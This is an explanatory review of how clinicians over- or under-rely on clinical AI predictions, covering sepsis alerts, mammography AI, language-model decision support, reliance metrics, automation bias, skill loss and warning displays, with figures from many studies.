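# Over-reliance on clinical AI predictions, override mechanisms and shadow-mode trials

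## How a model's prediction becomes a clinical decision

A clinical prediction model is software that turns patient data into a risk score, a classification or a suggested diagnosis. Hospitals use these models to identify inpatients who may soon deteriorate, to flag suspicious areas on scans and, more recently, to suggest diagnoses in ordinary prose. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimated from a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals that 70% used AI to predict risks for inpatients, 55% to help interpret medical images and 54% for clinical decision support.

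In most of these uses, a doctor or nurse sees the output and decides what to do, and the hospital relies on that person to notice when the output is wrong. Patients rely on this check too. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that 56% of surveyed US patients would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could overrule the AI, while only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. The check can fail when clinicians follow a wrong output (over-reliance) or when they reject or ignore a right one (under-reliance).

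### From patient record to treatment

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a common target for prediction because early antibiotics and fluids save lives. Epic Systems, whose electronic health record leads the US market, sells a sepsis model that runs inside the record. Hospitals using the model's second version numbered 731 by August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

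*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that computes a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using 66 features of the patient's record drawn from 900 candidate variables. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability, so 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis.

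The score reflects only what staff have measured and entered so far. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count has come back, because scores vary too much without one. At the four US health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 9.8% and 30.1% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it during that period, before a usable score was available.

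The next step is to set a threshold, the score above which the model triggers an alert or a recommendation. Epic recommended 25 for a first evaluation and left the final choice to each health system. A threshold that suits one system may not suit another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one of the four systems needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, even though each had tuned its version of the model to its own past patients.

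The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so statistics alone cannot determine it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between conservative and advanced surgery. If the model's probabilities are sound, a threshold of t means accepting (1 − t)/t unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. At the usual threshold of 10%, nine women with benign tumours undergo advanced surgery for every woman with cancer who does. Clinicians from different countries named thresholds from 5% (19 to one) to 40% (three to two).

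When a patient's sepsis score crosses the threshold, an alert in the record prompts the clinician to consider treatment. The clinician may examine the patient, order tests, start antibiotics or dismiss the alert. Many hospitals also let staff mute repeat alerts for several hours. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that a model improves outcomes only if it changes what clinicians do and the change benefits the patient. A correct alert may not change treatment, for example, if the patient is already on antibiotics.

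Sepsis predictions can come early enough to leave room for benefit. Wong and colleagues treated the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as the moment when staff themselves suspected sepsis. Correct predictions came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system, but these figures don't measure how well staff used the time.

### Alerts, image marks and written advice

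A risk alert concerns the whole patient and often an event that has not happened yet, so the clinician cannot check it by looking in one place. They have to reassess the patient, and they may not know for hours whether the alert was right.

Marks on medical images are easier to check. Transpara, a commercial breast-screening system, searches the four standard X-ray views for tiny calcium deposits and soft-tissue lesions, combines what it detects into suspicious regions and gives each region a score of up to 100. A proprietary look-up table then converts the highest region score into a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination, according to *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes the vendor's default settings, under which the software marks a region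 only if it scores above 42 and the whole examination scores 8 or more.

Displays differ between products. Of the two models in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, one lays a heatmap over the breast at risk scores of 10% or more, while the other frames a square region in each view and colours it from green to red as the risk rises. A radiologist can check a mark by looking at the marked area, but it is harder to check what the software left unmarked. Transpara's default settings, for example, leave a region that scored 40 unmarked, just like one that scored 2.

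Written advice from a language model usually comes without a score or threshold, so the clinician has to judge the suggested diagnosis or plan on its content. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) suggests that this takes much the same reasoning as working out the diagnosis from scratch, and that the effort may explain why good advice does not always help. No trial in that review tested the idea.

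### Sensitivity, specificity, PPV and AUROC

Four measures of accuracy recur in the research on all these systems. Three of them depend on the threshold.

| Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | patients with the condition who score at or above the threshold ÷ all patients with the condition |
| Specificity | patients without the condition who score below the threshold ÷ all patients without the condition |
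| Positive predictive value (PPV) | patients with the condition who score at or above the threshold ÷ all patients who score at or above the threshold |
| AUROC | pairs in which the patient with the condition has the higher score ÷ all pairs of one patient with the condition and one without |

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. In practice, clinicians see the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alerts that turn out to be correct. PPV is lower when the condition is rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

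AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, regardless of the threshold. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. ADNEX scored 0.91 in the data that Van Calster and colleagues used. They point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91 but put even a woman at extreme risk below the threshold for advanced surgery. They conclude that no AUROC value is high enough to call a model useful.

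The figure also depends on how the model's scores are evaluated. For the same patients, Tuttle and colleagues obtained 0.86 for Epic's model when they used the highest relevant score from each hospital stay, and 0.62 when they judged the repeated scores hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

### Four outcomes of a decision

All four measures describe the model alone. When the clinician's decision is included, each output has four possible outcomes. An override here means any decision not to follow the output, whether or not the clinician gives a reason.

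| | Clinician follows | Clinician overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

The labels match those in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, an experiment outside medicine. Each row has its own rate. Over-reliance is the fraction of wrong outputs that clinicians follow, and under-reliance is the fraction of right outputs that they do not follow. Since the denominators differ, a hospital can have a serious problem with one and hardly any with the other, or a problem with both.

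Records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, which had built a language model into their medical record system, give a rough picture of the bottom row in practice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 encounters and found actively harmful recommendations in 115. Of these, 67 (58%) appeared in the clinician's final notes. The top row is harder to interpret. The model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of encounters, yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. Some of that may be under-reliance, but clinicians also have no reason to edit their notes when the advice only confirms a good plan.

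Asking clinicians how much they trust a model is a poor substitute for counting how often they accept its recommendations. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

The table has a weakness of its own, since it uses only the final decision. A doctor who had already settled on the wrong diagnosis and then sees the model agree lands in the same cell as a doctor who abandoned the right one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 of them dealt with this by having people decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. (In 20 of the 22, though, the participants were novices, so these experiments are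 a thin guide to clinicians.)

The two-step method, which compares answers before and after advice, can give a very different picture of a group. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists usually didn't follow advice that contradicted their first answer, whether or not it was correct. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, they switched to it in 139 of 1,384 cases (about 10%). When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (about 86%).

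A case of over-reliance does not prove that the clinician reasoned badly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition fails to separate forming a correct belief about how often the AI is right from making the best decision with the information available. If a model is right 95% of the time and nothing about a particular patient suggests an error, following it is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. Over-reliance rates are best read as describing how the clinician and the model perform together, and blaming the clinician for a single case requires other evidence.

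### The accuracy of the team

For a decision with two options, such as treating or not treating, the two rates and the model's accuracy determine how often the final decision is right. Let p be the share of outputs that are right, u the rate of under-reliance and o the rate of over-reliance. The team is right when the model is right and the clinician follows it, or when the model is wrong and the clinician overrides it:

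team accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o)

In an invented example with p = 0.90, u = 0.10 and o = 0.60, the model is right in 900 of 1,000 decisions, and clinicians follow it in 810 of those. It is wrong in the other 100, and clinicians catch 40 of the errors. The team therefore makes 850 right decisions, an accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.90 for the model alone.

The shortfall comes from the clinicians' overrides, which corrected 40 decisions but made 90 wrong. Over-reliance cannot by itself make the team less accurate than the model, because clinicians who followed every output would match the model's score of 0.90. It does reduce the gain that was supposed to justify the check. With u at 0.10, the clinicians in this example would have to catch more than 90 of the 100 errors to beat the model. A better model makes this even harder. At p = 0.99 and the same u, they would reject 99 correct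 outputs in 1,000 decisions and have only 10 errors to catch.

The formula gives the best case, because when there are many possible diagnoses, a clinician who rejects a wrong one may still choose another wrong one. It also counts all mistakes equally. If the 40 errors that clinicians corrected were missed cancers, and the 90 correct decisions they changed to wrong ones led to extra blood tests, the team could be safer than the model even though the team was less accurate.

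The rate at which clinicians agree with the model would show none of this. In the invented example, they follow 870 outputs in 1,000, which looks reasonable for a model that is right 900 times. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) shows that if an AI is right in two thirds of cases and people follow it in two thirds, the team's accuracy can be anything from 33% to 100%, depending on whether people override right outputs or wrong ones.

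### Why a clinician's presence is no proof of safety

A doctor at the end of the process could catch a model's error, but having one there doesn't show how often doctors catch errors. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counted ten studies in which researchers gave clinicians incorrect AI advice, and the clinicians performed worse in nine of them.

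Clinicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 50 physicians that used six written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model long since surpassed by newer ones, had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A larger trial, with real patients, also found no clear gain. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on 9,691 patients in Kenya. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a language model and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. The trial found the tool safe, and after statistical adjustment the difference slightly favoured the model but was not significant.

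Hospitals often check only the model itself. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that, for 2024, 70.7% of US hospitals with machine learning in their record systems reported evaluating the accuracy of all or most of their models, and 58.1% evaluated and monitored models after introducing them. An accuracy evaluation estimates p, but not u or o.

Together, three methods can supply the missing numbers. In a shadow trial, the hospital runs the model on live patients but hides the output from the clinicians treating them. This measures p on the hospital's own patients, but it can't measure u or o because the clinicians have no output to react to. An override log records the model's output, what the clinician did, any reason given and what later happened to the patient. It can yield both rates if the hospital also tracks outcomes for patients whose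 clinicians followed the output. In a staged rollout, the hospital expands the model's use in steps and sets conditions that must be met before each one. This lets the hospital directly observe the left-hand side of the formula, meaning how well the model and its users decide together and how their patients fare.

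## How clinicians come to defer to a model

The over-reliance rate measures how often clinicians follow wrong outputs, but not why they do. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. Aviation researchers described it first, and later work found it in medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of tasks such as interpreting electrocardiograms, in which wrong advice from decision support software made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely.

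Deferring to a model is often sensible, but much of what leads clinicians to defer has little to do with whether the output is right, such as the order in which they see information or the wording of the advice.

### Acting on wrong outputs and missing what the model missed

Over-reliance produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error means acting on a wrong output, for example recalling a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow on her mammogram. An omission error means missing something because the software did not flag it.

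The best-known experiment on wrong suggestions in imaging is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, which is the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. With each mammogram the radiologists saw a suggested category. They believed that it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. Sánchez reports how often each group chose the right category:

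| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the groups performed almost alike. Experience made much difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced readers chose correctly less than half the time. A hospital that tested its readers only on cases where the model does well would miss this. However, the size of the drop in accuracy is a poor guide to ordinary practice, because 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the readings.

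In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme assess 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the system missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. On the false alarms, their specificity improved from 21% to 39%.

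So the readers were not simply obeying the marks, possibly because the system shows a suspicion score with each one, and a low score may reassure them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, two scored 35% and one 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without the AI, but only two did with it. If readers had just become less willing to recall anyone, they would also have missed more cancers and recalled fewer healthy women. The two figures alone cannot exclude this explanation, because all the readers read unaided first and with AI second.

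Second readers often fail to find cancers that a first reader missed, even when some of the first readers are people. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that already carried the annotations of a first reader, who was a radiologist in about half the cases and an AI in the rest. With each breast counted separately, the second readers dismissed 193 of the first readers' 394 false alarms but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first readers had missed. Part of the difference between these rates must arise because tumours that one reader overlooks are often hard to see.

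### Anchoring on a suggestion seen first

Anchoring is the influence of an early piece of information on a later judgement, even when the information is irrelevant or wrong. Rosbach and colleagues measured it in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later when they could see an AI's estimates.

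Researchers often express the pull of advice as the fraction of the distance that a person moves towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees 60% from the AI and settles on 50% has moved halfway towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. People give advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, but in one study, general practitioners who estimated cancer risk with an AI gave it a mean weight of about 0.54. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, so Rosbach and colleagues fitted a regression instead. In their model, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate.

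Moving halfway towards the AI's estimate is rational if that estimate is independent of one's own and about as accurate, and the experts' estimates did improve overall with the AI. The harm came when experts abandoned an estimate they had originally got right because the AI gave a wrong figure. Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of these reversals at about 7%, within the range of 6% to 11% from earlier studies in other specialties.

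An AI's suggestion can also reinforce a mistake the clinician has already made. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a pathology experiment in which the AI's recommendation sometimes matched a pathologist's wrong estimate. The pathologist then became more attached to that estimate, an effect called false confirmation. A count of reversals would not include these cases, because the pathologist keeps the same wrong answer.

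If anchoring makes clinicians defer to a model, they should defer less when they see its output after forming their own view. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested AI assistance for skin diagnosis on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Both groups deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

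A randomised trial seems at first to point the other way. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 US physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw its opinion at the outset and others only after recording their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% on average and the others 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, those who saw it first did 8.9 percentage points better.

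The two results are compatible. GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as either group of physicians in that trial, so physicians who moved towards its answers usually improved their scores. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their scores are little help in judging how the order affects a physician's chance of catching one. The comparison was also less clean than they had intended. Transcripts suggested that when physicians pasted in their own answers before asking for a second opinion, the model's supposedly independent analysis was partly based on those answers. A second opinion influenced in this way could confirm a physician's mistake.

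### Less searching once an answer is there

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained automation bias as a problem of how people allocate limited attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). On this account, a radiologist with an AI's marks on the screen spends attention on the marks and has less for the rest of the image.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers et al., 2025) tracked radiologists' eye movements as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI support, the radiologists looked longer at the lesions, covered less of the breast, and were more accurate. This narrower search helps when the AI marks the right place, but it could lead radiologists to miss a cancer elsewhere.

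Software prompts don't always narrow a reader's search, though. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, readers found lesions sooner when the software drew boxes on the image, but they also spent longer on each image and looked at more of the lungs.

It is also unclear whether less searching explains the missed cancers in the NHS experiment. On the cases where the AI missed a cancer, Taib and colleagues recorded 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the AI and 0.47 without, or about one fewer over a 30-second reading. That difference seems too small to account for a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked straight at the tumour and decided against recalling the woman because the software had left the area unmarked. If so, the problem was how they weighed the evidence, and a reminder to search the whole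 breast would not solve it.

### Trust after a run of correct outputs

Clinicians learn how far to trust a model partly by using it, and their early experience with a reasonably accurate model is mostly good. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions in their experiment correct to establish the system's credibility, and introduced errors only after that. Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the results can't show how much they added to later deference.

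A short run of correct outputs is weak evidence of reliability. If errors are independent, a model that is right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting ten cases in a row right, and a model that is right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance. Ten correct answers therefore do little to distinguish the two models, although the second makes twice as many errors. If a model fails mainly on a rare type of patient, a clinician may use it for months before seeing it fail.

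*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether seeing patients' outcomes corrects doctors' misplaced trust in an AI. The study recruited doctors through Prolific, an online survey platform, and analysed data from 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

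The classification did not predict who would benefit from the drug. In Experiment 1, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In Experiment 2, the drug had no effect, as 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 in Experiment 1 (70 minus 20) and 0 in Experiment 2.

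| | Experiment 1 (drug works) | Experiment 2 (drug useless) |
|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Effect size (d) for treatment | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Effect size (d) for ratings | 0.70 | 0.69 |

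The effect size d measures a difference in standard deviations, and 0.8 or more is conventionally considered large. On average, then, the doctors treated the two types of patient very differently and continued to believe that the drug worked better for one type. In Experiment 2, they also believed that an ineffective drug helped substantially.

The doctors' choices helped hide the error. In Experiment 1, they withheld the drug from only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, too few to learn how such patients do without it. Because the drug worked, the group that received it more often had more recoveries. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, so the label would have seemed accurate.

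That can't explain the result of Experiment 2, where both groups recovered equally often. But at the average treatment rates, a doctor would have seen about 16 recoveries after treatment among the "high sensitivity" patients and only about 8 among the "low sensitivity" patients. People tend to infer a cause when a treatment and a recovery often occur together, even if recovery is just as common without the treatment. The ratings fit this account, since the more often doctors gave the useless drug to "low sensitivity" patients, the more effective they thought it was for those patients (r = 0.57).

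In Experiment 1, neither a positive attitude to AI in general nor a belief that this AI was reliable had a significant effect on how closely doctors followed the labels. A questionnaire about these opinions would therefore not have helped a hospital identify the doctors most likely to defer.

Vinas and colleagues raise a more charitable reading, that going along with the label could be reasonable. The disease and drug were unknown, the doctors had no information about whether anyone had validated the AI, and clinicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This defence is stronger for the early treatment decisions than for the final ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing 60 outcomes. In real practice, clinicians know more about their patients than these doctors did, but they rarely learn the outcome within seconds and often never learn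 it.

### Time pressure

The evidence that time pressure causes deference is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues limited the time for half of the images. With less time, the experts gave more weight to the AI's figure, though still slightly less than to their own. They were no more likely to change a correct estimate to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI figure, but when they did, their final answers were further from the truth.

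Some other experiments found that people relied on automation more under time pressure, while others found that they relied on it less. In the pathology experiment on false confirmation, time pressure weakened the effect. These studies also set a time limit on one task at a time, which poorly reproduces the interruptions and fatigue of a hospital shift.

The effort of checking a model's output may do more than time pressure to make clinicians defer to it. Researchers long associated automation bias with people doing several tasks at once, such as pilots. Rosbach and colleagues cite work that also found it in people doing a single task, possibly because the automated output was hard to verify.

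### Fluent wording and citations

A language model's advice is fluently written, and readers may mistake good writing for good reasoning. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, fluent explanations of wrong answers misled lay people but not experienced primary care physicians.

Physicians may be more easily swayed by advice that looks well sourced. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. In their experiment, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone. They then read the system's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer.

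With the system's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer far less often when at least one cited source seemed to support the system's answer (8 of 23 cases) than when none did (23 of 25).

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random. They relied on each physician's judgement of the sources, and a physician who was already wavering may have read a source more generously. Still, the pattern is awkward for hospitals that count on citations as a safeguard, because checking the source, as a careful clinician should, made the wrong answer more convincing in these cases.

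### The trial by Qazi and colleagues

Training is another common safeguard. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial to measure automation bias in physicians who use ChatGPT. All 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o (an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced) as well as ordinary reference works.

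The 22 physicians in the control group received sound recommendations, while the other 22 received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Three assessors, who didn't know which group a physician belonged to, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average score of 84.9% in the control group and 73.3% in the group with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the control group and 76.1% in the group with planted errors.

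The average of 73.3% covers all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the physicians did as well on those three as the control group did, they would have averaged about 62% on the three with errors. Consulting the model was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in either group did so. The effect on physicians who read a planted error could therefore be larger.

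The trial is less informative about training because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group. It shows that a 20-hour course did not make these physicians immune, but the course may have helped them to some degree.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in reply that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information rather than anything specific to automation. A physician who reads a mistaken radiology report or a colleague's wrong diagnosis in a referral letter would probably do worse too, and that would not be called automation bias. The trial compared right and wrong advice from the same source, so it could not separate the effect of the error from the effect of the source.

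To separate them, a trial would need a group of physicians who receive the same planted errors in the same words but believe a human colleague wrote them. If their scores fell as far as those of physicians who believed the advice came from an AI, the objection would stand. If the AI label led to a larger fall, the difference would measure automation bias. A group with no advice would also be useful, because the control group in the existing trial received sound advice. Some of the 14-point gap may therefore reflect the loss of that advice rather than harm from the errors.

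Gaube and colleagues had already run an experiment close to the one the objection calls for. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) explains that humans wrote all the advice in that experiment and that the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether or not it was labelled as AI advice, which supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. Earlier work by Vinas and colleagues also gives them some support, since internet volunteers followed worthless labels in the same way when the instructions did not attribute them to an AI.

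The breast-screening experiment by Sossavi and colleagues suggests that radiologists are more critical of an AI than of each other. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader corrected it were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI rather than a radiologist. Telling second readers whether the first reader was a radiologist or the AI raised the rate of corrections from 13.6% to 19.1%.

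This result warrants caution because the AI and the radiologists made different mistakes, and some of the AI's were easy to spot. Second readers dismissed its marks on large benign calcifications in 29 of 46 cases, but on benign masses in only 9 of 42. They had also read a summary of the AI's common failures before they began. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software.

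On present evidence, labelling a wrong suggestion "AI" does little by itself to make clinicians believe it. A model's errors are still no safer than a colleague's, because a model can repeat the same mistake for every clinician who uses it, while a colleague misleads only the few doctors who ask for an opinion.

### Skill loss

Deference can also build up slowly. A clinician who leaves part of a task to a model for months may become worse at doing it alone, and then be less able to notice when the model is wrong.

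The first direct evidence came from colonoscopy, where AI systems mark possible polyps on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%).

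A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have varied with the season or followed an unrelated trend. A control group of similar centres that did not introduce AI during the same months would have provided a check on all of these, but the study had none.

Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. In the second period they were using AI for some patients and not for others, and a doctor used to seeing a box around each polyp might look less actively when the AI is off. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, mention an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less when they had AI support. Looking less actively would be a habit,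 and it could fade if the doctors stopped using AI altogether.

Pedersen and colleagues ran a prospective trial in which 13 Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The outcome was the share of procedures in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
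|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after it stopped using AI than before it started. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, so it overlaps with the Polish estimate. The outcomes also differed, because the Norwegian trial did not count small polyps. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI while they had it. They may have mostly ignored it, which would have given them little chance to become dependent on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning. On average, almost a year and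 a half separated the first phase from the last, and ordinary practice over that time could have masked a loss of skill.

Other evidence points against lasting harm. Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years after the introduction of AI and found no decline in their detection rates when they worked without it, although Pedersen and colleagues warn that ordinary learning is again a confounder over so long a period. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better in independent colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. That study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

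## Which changes to display and training reduce over-reliance

A hospital can help clinicians catch more of a model's errors by changing what the screen shows, when it shows it, or what staff learn beforehand. It is fairly easy to make clinicians more suspicious of the model in general, but harder to make them more suspicious only of its wrong outputs. A general loss of trust reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

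The formula for team accuracy shows that if a model is right with probability p, one extra point of under-reliance cancels the benefit of cutting over-reliance by p/(1 − p) points. For a model that is right 90% of the time, over-reliance has to fall by more than nine points to outweigh one extra point of under-reliance, if all mistakes are equally serious. Experiments usually contain far more wrong outputs than a hospital would tolerate, so they make suspicion of the model look less harmful than it would be in practice.

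### Warnings beside the advice

In the first trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, planted errors still misled physicians who had 20 hours of AI training. Their next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a warning display. They randomised 72 AI-trained physicians, who each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a nudge, a change to the display that steers attention without restricting choice.

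The nudge has two parts. At the top of the panel, physicians see ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, which is meant to correct excessive trust in the model as a whole. Beside each recommendation, they see a numeric rating and a traffic light, which are meant to direct their limited attention to the cases that need it. According to the trial's registry entry, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the light's colour. Red means the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange means it is above that level but below 100%, and green means all three models are completely confident. A standard safety warning stays on the screen even when the light is green.

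Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the answers, and physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This figure pools all six cases, so it doesn't separate the effect on wrong advice from the effect on right advice. The average gain would be 7.6 points if scores rose by 15.2 on the flawed cases and stayed the same on the sound ones. It would also be 7.6 if scores rose by 20 on the flawed cases and fell by 4.8 on the sound ones, which could happen if the colours made physicians doubt good advice. In a clinic where 5% of recommendations were wrong, the first pattern would raise the average score by about 0.8 points and the second would lower it by about 3.6. The colours might instead have helped on the sound cases, by reassuring physicians who would otherwise have rejected good advice.

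The rule for orange may be a problem when the advice is correct, because a correct recommendation that the three models rate at 97% gets the same colour as one rated barely above ChatGPT's usual accuracy. If most correct advice is orange, physicians learn little from the colour.

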